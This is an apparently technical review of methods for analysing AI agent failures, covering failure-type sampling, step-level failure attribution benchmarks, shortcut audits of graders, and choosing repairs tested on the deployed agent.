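The gains over the unmodified agent are less certain than the gap between the groups. According to the results table, the study used a GPT-5.2 agent, but according to the protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the modified versions, and the unmodified agent passed 22 of 50 development tasks (44%). If the right baseline is closer to 44% than to 27%, the engineers with Claude Code's report did not improve the agent on average, and those with Insights Generator's report gained about 13 points.

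A second experiment used APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Sixteen engineers, eight per report, each had two hours to change the agent. The unmodified agent solved 19.4% of 144 new tasks, compared with 20.5% after changes based on Insights Generator's report and 18.4% after changes based on Claude Code's. The difference between the reports was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Neither report improved the agent much, since even the better one added only about one and a half solved tasks out of 144.

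The researchers also asked twelve experts to rate 23 findings about the spreadsheet agent, taken from one report by each system. The findings averaged 4.25 out of 5 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for Claude Code. The experts barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Their ratings thus barely reflected the 14-point gap in what engineers achieved with such reports.

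### Letting a coding agent make the changes

In an automated version of the test, Claude Code replaces the engineers. It reads the report and modifies the harness, the new version attempts the training tasks, and Insights Generator writes a new report on the resulting trajectories. The cycle stops when the score on a separate set of validation tasks no longer improves. For comparison, Manglik and colleagues gave Claude Code a rival report, the raw trajectories without a report, or only the harness code.

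| What Claude Code received | Spreadsheets, trial 1 | Spreadsheets, trial 2 | APEX-Agents, round chosen by validation | APEX-Agents, best round on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator's report | 80% | 87.9% | 28 of 144 | 42 of 144 |
| Claude Code's report | 76% | 81.8% | 23 | 32 |
| Raw trajectories | – | 82.8% | 39 | 39 |
| Harness code only | 80% | 75.8% | 35 | 35 |

The unmodified agent passed 41–44% of the spreadsheet tasks and an average of 30.8 of the APEX-Agents tasks. So most of the improvement on spreadsheets required no examples of failures, because Claude Code could identify what to fix from the harness code. Adding Insights Generator's report made no difference in the first trial but raised the score by 12 points in the second, to five points above the score with raw trajectories.

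The published headline result on APEX-Agents, the 42 solved tasks in the last column, comes from picking the best of Insights Generator's seven rounds by test score. The raw trajectories had only two rounds to pick from. If the round is picked by validation score instead, as it would have to be in practice, the agent solves 28 tasks with Insights Generator's report, fewer than the unmodified agent and 11 fewer than with the raw trajectories. Validation scores predicted test scores poorly on this benchmark and each figure comes from a single trial, so the ranking could easily change. Still, these results don't justify paying about $174 a round for the analysis.

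Changing an agent without looking at its failures can make it worse. In one of the spreadsheet runs, Claude Code had only the harness code to work from, and the success rate reached 80% after one round. Claude Code then added an instruction to write a best estimate whenever the agent was unsure of a value, and the success rate fell to 58%. The agent newly failed 13 tasks, 12 of them because it filled in cells that should have stayed empty.

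The types also change as the agent improves. In the first round, 84% of the spreadsheet failures came from formulas the agent had stored as plain text. By the third round, the report described a bug that made the harness run the model's ordinary prose as Python code. Developers therefore need to group the failures again after each substantial change. Forge starts a new list of types after writing each batch of training tasks.

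### Drawing cases from each type

Once the developer has grouped the failures into types, they have to choose which failures to use. Suppose an AI agent that books travel has failed 100 times. In 70 runs it misread a nightly rate, in 25 it looked only at the first page of search results, and in 5 it booked the hotel for the wrong date because the train arrived after midnight. The developer wants to show 12 of these failures to an LLM that will revise the agent's prompt.

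| Fault | Failures | Random draw, on average | In proportion to frequency | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread nightly rate | 70 | 8.4 | 8 | 4 |
| First page only | 25 | 3.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong date | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |

A random draw misses the wrong-date fault 52% of the time. It includes two or more examples, enough for a reader to suspect a pattern, only 11% of the time. Stratified sampling removes this luck by drawing separately from each type. The developer can draw from each type in proportion to its frequency or draw the same number from each.

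Equal shares make sense when an eighth misread rate would teach the LLM nothing that the first four did not. But they can mislead the LLM about which type of failure matters more. If the 100 failures came from 200 tasks, eliminating the misread rates could raise the success rate by up to 35 percentage points, and eliminating the wrong dates by at most 2.5. Four examples of each don't show this difference, so the developer should include the counts.

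Automatic prompt optimisers, which have an LLM revise a prompt after seeing how it performed, don't necessarily sort failures by type. A common one is GEPA, in which the LLM reflects on trajectories to propose better prompts. Yuan and Qian describe optimisers of this kind as drawing small batches from a fixed set of training tasks. In Forge's search loop, which GEPA inspired, the program shuffles the tasks, works through them in batches and reshuffles them at the end. The LLM that rewrites the prompt receives only the runs in the current batch that fell short of a perfect score. Every task gets used, but each type of fault appears only as often as it occurs, so misread rates would dominate most batches from the travel agent.

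Forge does use the types when it writes new training tasks. It divides the number of tasks to attempt among the types in proportion to their frequency, and an LLM models each new task on one of the stored failures. Yuan and Qian added the parts of the system one by one and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.7 |
| Prompt search on the existing tasks | 64.2 |
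| + new tasks modelled on random training tasks | 62.4 |
| + new tasks guided by failure types | 68.2 |
| + four kinds of variation on each type | 72.2 |

Adding random training tasks lowered the score slightly, so more tasks alone did not help. The table supports aiming new tasks at observed types of failure, but doesn't show whether proportional shares are better than equal ones. The variations include tasks where the lesson does not apply. In one failure, a program answered "Michael J. Fox" when the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". From that alone, an LLM might learn to always give a person's full name, so Forge also wrote a question that asks for the actor's professional name.

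*MemSteer* comes closer to testing the sampling itself. Huang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *MemSteer*, worked on agents that answer questions from a person's stored emails, photos and videos. An LLM writes practice questions from selected records, so the system knows which records each answer requires. When an agent answers wrongly, a program sorts the failure by three rules:

- If the answering model received all the required records and passages, it is an answering failure.
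- If something was missing and at least one missing record cannot be recovered from the agent's memory, it is a storage failure.
- If something was missing but the memory contains all the missing records, it is a retrieval failure.

The rules classify each failure by where the system lost the information. By the same logic, the Lyon agent's mistake would be an answering failure if the search results showed "per night" next to the price, because the agent had what it needed and misread it. This sorting is repeatable and takes little effort, but it works only when someone knows what evidence the right answer needs.

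An LLM then reads a sample of failures and proposes changes to how the memory stores, retrieves and presents records. The system keeps a change only if accuracy on validation questions rises. Huang and colleagues ran this process for 20 rounds with four kinds of sample:

- **Random 30:** up to 30 failures drawn at random, each with the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and a list of what it retrieved.
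- **Random 30 plus evidence:** the same, with the records that the answer required.
- **Random 30 plus diagnosis:** the same again, with the type of failure and the missing records named.
- **Up to ten per type:** the same information as with diagnosis, but with cases drawn separately from the storage, retrieval and answering failures.

The paper has exact numbers only for the original memory and for the version that samples by type. It shows the other three as bars in a chart.

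| | Original memory | Up to ten per type |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 1,013 questions | 54.9 | 68.3 |
| Recall, 1,013 questions | 61.7 | 84.1 |
| Score, 31 hard questions | 8.2 | 29.1 |
| Recall, 31 hard questions | 10.0 | 43.6 |

Recall here is the percentage of the required records that appear among the first ten retrieved. Adding the evidence to a random sample helped only a little. Adding the diagnosis helped more, especially with recall, so an LLM seems to benefit from knowing the type of failure even when the sample is random. Sampling by type had the highest scores on both sets of questions, but the random sample with diagnosis had higher recall on the hard questions. There were only 31 hard questions, so each one is worth more than three points, and chance could explain either method's advantage on them. The case for sampling by type is reasonable, but this experiment adds only modest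 support to it.

### When lessons from failures do harm

A sample can also include successes. On two of the benchmarks in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, agents did best with lessons from both failed and successful runs, and did better with lessons from failed runs alone than from successful runs alone. The two benchmarks are *PlanCraft*, in which an agent crafts objects in Minecraft, and *ScienceWorld*, which simulates school science experiments.

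An average score can hide the damage that lessons do, so the study also measures gain, the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and regression, the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. Regression was highest when all the lessons came from failures, at 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. When the agent could also open the trajectory behind each lesson, regression fell to 7.1% and 8.9%.

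Not all of this is the fault of the lessons. Across all eight test sets in the study, simply running the agent again without any memory produced a regression of 9.7%. To separate harm from bad luck, an LLM examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. It traced 52% of them to a lesson that the agent had followed:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
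| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The lesson did not apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

Failed runs are especially prone to producing wrong lessons. The LLM that writes the lesson is told that the run failed but not which step caused the failure, so it may attribute the failure to a harmless step. In PlanCraft, one lesson from a failed run ruled out a crafting procedure that works. The agent followed that lesson and failed. When it could also open the earlier trajectories, it found a successful run that had used the procedure, and it solved the task.

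The number of lessons also matters. Nguyen and colleagues let an LLM add lessons to an agent's list without removing any, for 1,000 training steps on FiNER, a benchmark for labelling figures in financial documents. Accuracy on validation tasks peaked at 57% after 150 steps. By the end, the list had 919 entries totalling about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had dropped to 7%. In 72% of the validation samples, the agent no longer produced a final answer that the program could read.

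Their alternative lets the LLM rewrite, merge and delete entries. It also shows the LLM similar earlier failures before the LLM diagnoses the cause of a new one. With both changes, final accuracy rose from 53.6% to 59.7% on FiNER and from 70.0% to 80.5% on the financial-reasoning tasks where so many failures had repeated.

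## Finding the step that caused a failure

To write a sound lesson from a failed run, an LLM has to identify the step that caused the failure. The usual target is the decisive step, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues define as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. On the Lyon trip, the decisive step was buying the €170 ticket.

The definition describes an experiment in which researchers return to the step, change it and see how the run ends. They rarely carry it out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) used two LLMs to classify 41 papers on agent failures. One LLM found a single paper that restored the situation partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. More often, a person or an LLM reads the finished trajectory and imagines how the run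 would have ended if the step had been corrected.

The experiment can also go wrong if the saved copy of the environment is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored it from each copy. Tools in this environment fail at random. With a failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and with a rate of 20%, 20 did. The copies had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When this was added, all the restored runs matched the original.

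### When there is no single decisive step

Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied an agent that serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They searched each failed run for the first action that made the customer's goal impossible to achieve, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while it could still have finished the task.

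By convention, such a run is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always picking the last step, without reading anything, therefore matches 67% to 96% of the labels in this study. On failures where a replay confirms the decisive step, this rule does little better than chance. It also doesn't help repair runs. Canale and Soulis (2026) found in *ReplayRCA* that restricting a strong model to the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points when they judged diagnoses by whether the agent then succeeded.

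Experts can also reasonably blame different steps, because they have different ideas of what a good run looks like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to annotate 289 failed runs by teams of agents. Each expert judged every step independently, explained what was wrong with it and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which step was faulty in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem in code. On the Lyon trip, whether an expert blames the ticket or the room may depend on whether they expect an agent to compare hotels first.

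In and colleagues keep the experts' disagreement in their benchmark, MP-Bench. They rank the steps of each run by the share of experts who marked them as faulty, so a developer can start with the steps all three marked. They also found that an LLM, when asked several times, picks steps that match the views of different experts. They attribute the poor results on earlier benchmarks largely to those benchmarks accepting only one right answer. That is plausible, but several guesses checked against several accepted answers will also match more often by luck.

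People do not always disagree this much. *AgentRx* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for its hand-made labels of 170 failed runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who sorted failures on software tasks by cause reached 0.929. Sorting by cause is easier than finding the exact step, and In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like. A developer who wants consistent labels should write down which strategies count as acceptable before labelling starts.

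### Three ways of asking an LLM

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average 52 steps, with the longest reaching 130. The researchers tried three ways of asking an LLM for the decisive step:

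- **The whole log at once.** The LLM reads the complete trajectory and names a step. It can judge early steps by their consequences, but it has to find one error in a long record.
- **Step by step.** The LLM sees the run unfold and says after each step whether that step is the error. It stops at the first yes. On the Lyon trip it would see the ticket purchase before any hotel prices, so it would probably let the ticket pass and blame the room.
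- **Binary search.** The LLM says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A run of 128 steps takes only seven questions, but a single wrong answer rules out the right step for good.

The 2025 results were poor. Naagarajan and Streif cite step accuracies of 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones, while a random guess on a ten-step run is right 10% of the time. None of the three ways of asking was clearly the best. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, and binary search had the highest accuracy of the three on short runs (22.2%) but the lowest on long ones (4.6%).

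Newer models do better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models by prompting them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the labelled step in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long runs, so the best result, 11 out of 28, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 58%. Naming the responsible agent was much easier. On the long runs, Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36%.

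### Following an error to its consequences

An early mistake often leads to later steps that look worse. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover. A grader that looks for the most obviously bad step will pick one of the recovery attempts. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination, and two methods from October 2026 are meant to correct for it.

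DeFA, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, developed, has an LLM map how the steps depend on one another:

1. The LLM records which steps use information, instructions or results from earlier ones. It handles a long run in segments, reading one in full alongside summaries of the others.
2. It lists every step that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect's error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it.
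4. It compares the suspects and picks the one whose correction would have rescued the run.

In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the team reports at step 19 that the rankings share five films. The right answer is six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent left it out of the comparison, so DeFA attributes the failure to step 16.

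Deng and colleagues ran all the methods with the same model, GLM-5.2. They tested them on Who&When and on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark in which researchers planted the errors.

| Method | Right step, Who&When | Right step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| Best of four other recent methods | 43.5% | 72.0% |
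| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

The links between steps account for much of DeFA's lead. When the final comparison used the same suspects without the links, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. But DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time on the longest runs (33 to 130 steps), where a developer would most like to avoid reading the log. DeFA's answer is within three steps of the label in 71.7% of runs, but this is a loose standard because most runs in Who&When have ten steps or fewer. In a ten-step run, always answering "step 5" comes within three steps of seven of the ten possible labels.

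SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, doesn't ask the LLM anything. It runs an open-weight model over the trajectory and uses the numbers the model computes internally for each step. Most steps even in a failed run are sound, so a collection of failed runs shows what ordinary steps look like to the model. SOAP finds the main directions in which these internal numbers vary, selects a band of them, and gives a high error score S to steps that fit the band poorly. It then passes some of the blame backwards:

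new score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is the average error score of the steps after i, each weighted by how much the model attended to step i while processing it. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much blame moves.

Using a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. Zheng and colleagues got similar results from much larger commercial models, though on different subsets of the runs. Passing blame back to earlier steps raised SOAP's accuracy on the short runs from 39.2% to 47.6%, but added only about one percentage point on the long runs, where errors have more time to spread. SOAP learns what ordinary steps look like without step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

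### Planting errors in successful runs

Labelling failures by hand is slow, and people can dispute the labels. Planting the errors avoids both problems. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, introduces an error at one step and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs in which this turns success into failure. On the Lyon trip, for example, we could take a run in which the agent bought the €110 ticket and tell it at that step to prefer direct trains. The new run would go over budget, and we would know the cause. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, each labelled with the faulty step, the responsible agent and one of 18 types of error.

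Given the whole log, GLM-5.2 finds 69.7% of these planted errors but only 17.9% of the labelled steps in Who&When. Differences in run length and label quality may explain part of the gap. Planted errors may also leave traces that make them easier to find.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent from *Who&When Pro* that plays a text game. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step had noted that the book was not there. A reader has to compare the two steps to see the error. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that can't make such comparisons because it scores each step separately, counting the words and giving more weight to rarer ones. It then picks the step with the highest score. On tasks it had not seen in training, it found the planted error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which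 read the entire run, found it in 58.8% of them.

The classifier still found 98.4% of the errors after Xu and Gao deleted telltale phrases such as "repetitive loop", so those phrases do not explain the result. The words with the most weight were ordinary ones such as "already", "so" and "now". The agent may have stated its mistakes so plainly that one step is enough to recognise them, or the instruction that caused the error may have changed how the agent wrote. The audit doesn't show which explanation is correct. In either case, a grader can score 100% without comparing steps.

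ALFAgent's runs contain an even simpler clue. The agent normally writes its reasoning at each step, but the steps generated after the planted error have none. The last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. To find out which graders relied on this clue, Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error where it was. They tested ordinary LLMs and two small Qwen models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, training each small model twice.

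| Grader | Right step, original runs | Change after adding reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 points |
| Word-count classifier | 100% | −9.0 points |
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | −30.9 and −35.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.7–100% | −97.7 and −99.0 points |

The classifier has no information about where the reasoning stops, so its drop in score shows how much the added text alone might affect a grader. The fine-tuned models' scores dropped far more, which means they had learned to rely on where the reasoning ends. They would have beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points on a leaderboard, but they would be useless when the agent keeps reasoning after its mistake, as agents normally do.

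### Failures that agents make on their own

Another benchmark, AFTraj, allows a comparison between planted and natural errors because its test set has 108 planted errors and 55 failures that agents produced unaided. The grader sees a growing part of each run, and its answer is the step it names when it first raises an alarm. Xu and Gao also tried the word-count approach on this benchmark, with a classifier trained on other AFTraj tasks.

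| Grader | Natural failures | Planted errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 score equally well overall, but GPT-4.1 leads by 34.5 points on natural failures (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 52.0). A developer's own failures are all natural, so the overall score would mislead them badly.

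The type of task may explain some of the difference. Every coding failure in the test set is planted, while most failures on tool and environment tasks are natural. On the tool and environment tasks alone, the classifier's accuracy was only 12.5 points higher on planted errors than on natural ones, and with 68 failures that difference could be due to chance.

### Four tests for an attribution benchmark

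Xu and Gao turned their audit into four tests that require no new labels, so a developer can run them on a public benchmark or a private collection of labelled failures before trusting a grader's score.

1. **Restrict the input.** Check whether a predictor that sees only a small part of each run can find the labelled step. The cheapest predictors always name the first, middle or last step. Naagarajan and Streif choose the best of these rules on half of the runs, measure it on the other half and report how far the grader beats it. The next thing to try is a word-count classifier that reads single steps, with no task appearing in both training and test data. On the video runs in *Who&When Pro*, always naming the last step was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.
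2. **Move the clue.** If a clue gives the answer away, change it without changing the error, and record both the grader's new answers and its accuracy. The answers alone are not enough. When Xu and Gao extended the reasoning to the last step, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved there, which might suggest that the clue did not matter. The loss of accuracy showed that it did.
3. **Score the remaining runs.** Measure the grader on the runs where the simple predictor is wrong, and also count the runs where only the predictor is right. On one set of 168 video runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the last-step rule missed. This looks impressive until one learns that it missed 39 errors that the rule found.
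4. **Change the mix and the measure.** Calculate separate scores for planted and natural failures, and see whether the ranking of graders holds for the mix that the developer expects. Then try a stricter measure.

Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a team were at fault, shows why the choice of measure matters. Its usual score, micro-F1, gives partial credit for naming some of the right agents. GPT-4.1 scores 50.0 out of 100, close to the 49.2 scored by blaming every agent in every conversation. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

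The four tests only check whether a grader could have scored well without reading the run. A grader that passes all four may still be wrong about individual runs, and it will still lose marks if it picks a different but equally defensible step as the cause.

### Using benchmarks with planted errors

Planted errors are still useful because they are easy to produce in large numbers, they can cover types of error that rarely occur naturally, and replay supports the claim that the labelled step changed the outcome. But developers can't use a score on planted errors to estimate how well a grader will diagnose real failures. DeFA's 80.3% on *Who&When Pro* needs particular caution. In smolagents, another agent framework in the benchmark, a word-count classifier found 95.2% of the planted errors from the reasoning in single steps. ALFAgent and smolagents together supply 57% of the benchmark's text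 runs, although Deng and colleagues drew their 300 runs from eight frameworks.

Results differ on whether the type of error is easier to identify than the step. *VERSE* (2026), which replayed the runs of a coding agent, found that reading a trajectory reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. On *Who&When Pro*, however, DeFA named the right step in 76–80% of runs, depending on the model, and the right type in only 34–41%. Choosing among many narrow types is hard, so a developer who wants to group failures may get better results from a short list. TRAIL, a 2025 collection of trajectories annotated by people, offers another set of error types to start from.

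Training on artificial errors has had mixed results. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on replayed runs and planted faults. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 points. But when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested StepFinder, which also learns from artificially corrupted runs, it found only 16% of the decisive steps in short Who&When runs. Anyone who trains a grader this way should test it on natural failures from agents whose runs were not used in training.

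Natural failures can contain shortcuts too. In a separate set of 320 natural failures from AFTraj, Xu and Gao trained a classifier that used only each step's position, length, speaker and formatting. It found the labelled step 63.1% of the time. A developer should therefore compare any grader with simple rules on natural failures as well.

The most relevant test set is a sample of the developer's own failures. One person working at the pace of the Who&When experts would take about 23 hours to label 50 failures. A sample of that size can expose a grader that relies on shortcuts, as the 55 natural failures in AFTraj did, but it won't distinguish between two graders whose accuracy differs by five or ten points.

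Deng and colleagues also tested whether better attribution improves the agent. They used DeFA to analyse failed runs in Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from trajectories into written instructions for an agent, and compared it with Trace2Skill's own analysis. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, DeFA raised the agent's success rate by 6 to 15 points over that baseline in all four combinations of model and starting instructions. With only 100 tasks, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but improvement in all four combinations is encouraging. The comparison needed no step labels because a program could check the finished spreadsheets.

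## Testing a repair on the agent that will use it

A developer who knows which step was at fault still has to choose what the agent should do instead. Canale and Soulis had 13 strong models read 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office and replace one action in each. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models picked in 87% of runs, more often than any other model. But when the original agent continued from each replacement, GPT-6 Astra came eighth at repairing the runs. The differences between models were too small for a reliable ranking. Across the models, agreement with the others about the step was only loosely related to success at repairing the run (a rank correlation of 0.43).

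Developers often let a stronger model, a planning program or an LLM that reads the log choose the repair. They assume that the repair that looks best to this evaluator is also best for the executor, the agent that has to carry on afterwards. Liao and Liang measured how much the deployed agent loses when that assumption is wrong, a problem they call evaluator–executor mismatch.

### Net gain and selection loss

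Agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis returned to a random step of a failed run and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Chance recovery was much rarer in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 536 failures by teams of agents on web tasks. Restarting the task, with up to three attempts, fixed at most 6.9% of the failures, even when the team received feedback on its failed answer. A single targeted change partway through the run fixed 20.2%.

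A repair should therefore get credit only for the success it adds. Liao and Liang call this its net gain:

R(repair) = P(success after the repair) − P(success after the original action)

Both probabilities come from rollouts of the same agent from the same step. Suppose a developer has three candidate repairs for the Lyon trip and runs the deployed agent ten times from each candidate and each original action:

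| Repair | Success after original action | Success after repair | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: search for hotels before trains | 50% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Step 2: search for hotels before buying a ticket | 0% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Step 2: buy the €110 ticket | 0% | 90% | 0.9 |

No run can succeed after the agent has bought the €170 ticket, so the success rate to subtract at step 2 is zero. From step 1, the agent buys the cheaper ticket half the time even without the repair.

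Now suppose the developer tests the repairs on a stronger model that reads hotel prices correctly. It succeeds every time after either repair at step 2, so both have a net gain of 1.0 and the developer has to toss a coin. The deployed agent then gains 0.65 on average instead of 0.9. The difference of 0.25 is the selection loss:

L = average over all failures of [R(choice from the agent's own rollouts) − R(evaluator's choice)]

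Both values of R are measured on the deployed agent, no matter who made the choice. As with top-ranked failure cases, they must come from fresh rollouts that weren't used to make that choice.

A repair can have a negative net gain. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and confirm this by email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five rollouts, compared with one in five after its original email. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent then failed all five rollouts, compared with two in five when it repeated its original refund.

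### Sixty failures, three steps and 21 starting points

Liao and Liang used four text environments in which they could return to any step of a run:

- **ALFWorld**, a simulated household where the agent finds and moves objects and cannot see inside closed containers.
- **WebShop**, a simulated online store that scores each purchase from 0 to 1. The average score takes the place of the success probability.
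- **A gridworld**, a five-by-five grid with a key, a locked door, a gem and a trap, all in plain view.
- **τ²-bench**, in which the agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline.

In the main tests, the researchers repaired failures by two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (7 and 8 billion parameters), in ALFWorld and WebShop. For each model and environment, they took the first 60 failures without checking whether any could be repaired. They also built smaller "screened" sets of 34 gridworld failures and 30 ALFWorld failures for which early rollouts had shown that some repair helped.

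In the main tests, the researchers picked an early, a middle and a late step from each run. The candidates at each step included two suggestions from each of three LLMs that had read the log, one random action and one action from a program with access to the hidden state of the environment. In ALFWorld, this program was a planner with access to the contents of the containers. With the original actions included, each ALFWorld failure had about 21 starting points. The deployed agent ran ten times from each. The researchers used five of these rollouts to choose a repair and the other five to score it, then averaged the results over 50 random splits of the ten.

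### What a substitute costs

The table shows how much the deployed agent loses when its repairs are chosen using another model's rollouts. Each model had five rollouts per candidate. The value of selection is the difference between choosing with the agent's own rollouts and choosing at random.

| Environment | Deployed agent | Model used for choosing | Selection loss | Value of selection | Share lost |
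|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 0.255 | 0.707 | 36% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.074 | 0.707 | 11% |
| ALFWorld | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.098 | 0.737 | 13% |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 0.073 | 0.163 | 45% |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.163 | 49% |
| WebShop | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.166 | 0.314 | 53% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 0.026 | 0.099 | 26% |

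In ALFWorld, the larger model from the same family was a much worse substitute than a similar-sized model from another family. The small loss on τ²-bench is weak evidence about mismatch, because the agent's original action already succeeded in half of the rollouts and there was little to gain from any repair. The τ²-bench set was too uninformative to confirm or rule out a loss, according to a rule Liao and Liang set beforehand.

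Greedy replay is another common shortcut. The developer runs the deployed agent once per candidate with its randomness switched off, so it always produces the most likely next word. Greedy replay lost 0.08 to 0.13 in ALFWorld and 0.06 to 0.13 in WebShop. It uses the right model but tests behaviour the agent won't show in use. A greedy agent also tends to get stuck repeating its mistakes. In the gridworld, greedy replay lost 0.23, and letting the agent choose randomly whenever it returned to an earlier position recovered 0.10 of that.

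Running the substitute more often improves its choices only slowly. In ALFWorld, the 14B model ran 20 rollouts per candidate and chose repairs worth 0.63 to the 7B agent. These were no better than the repairs the 7B agent chose for itself after one rollout per candidate, and the 20 rollouts took more than 30 times as much computing time.

Part of the trouble is that a stronger model may not need the repair. In one household run from the screened set, going to the fridge was the best repair for both models, but at different steps. The 7B agent gained most from it at step 0. The 14B model already succeeded from there unaided, so in its rollouts the repair did best at step 20. But the loss was still 0.17 in the 41 runs where the 14B model succeeded less than half the time without a repair at the 7B agent's best step.

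The two models also benefit from different repairs. Liao and Liang took the 37 runs in which the models' best candidates differed and ran both models 30 more times from each candidate. The 7B agent did 0.33 better with its own candidate than with the other model's, and the 14B model did 0.18 better with its own. In such cases, using more rollouts of the 14B model to choose a repair for the 7B agent would only make the wrong choice more certain. Llama's rollouts mostly failed to distinguish between repairs that mattered to the 7B agent, rather than showing an opposite preference.

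### The same agent after training

An agent changes as it learns from its repairs, so it soon differs from the agent they were tested on. Liao and Liang fine-tuned the 7B agent on 558 repairs that had worked in its own rollouts, mixed with an equal number of steps from its successful runs. They trained four versions, two of them on repairs chosen without the planner's suggestions. When started from the steps in the 60 failed runs, which came from games not used in training, the original agent succeeded 12% of the time and the trained versions succeeded 21% to 46% of the time. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn from verified repairs, although training on steps from successful runs may account for some of the gain.

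The trained versions were very poor at choosing repairs for the original agent. They lost 0.55 to 0.60, which is more than twice what the 14B model lost and about 80% of the benefit of selection. They did about equally well after repairs that made a large difference to the original agent, even in runs where they still needed help themselves. Liao and Liang analysed the first two versions only after seeing the data, but they predicted the result for the other two before training them.

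The reverse mismatch did little harm. Using the original agent's rollouts to choose repairs for the trained versions led to a loss of only 0.02 to 0.05, because the trained versions had little left to gain. They no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the steps where the original agent did. Where they still needed one, the old repair was about as good as the best new one. A developer who trains an agent in several rounds can therefore keep the old repairs but should first check which steps still need them.

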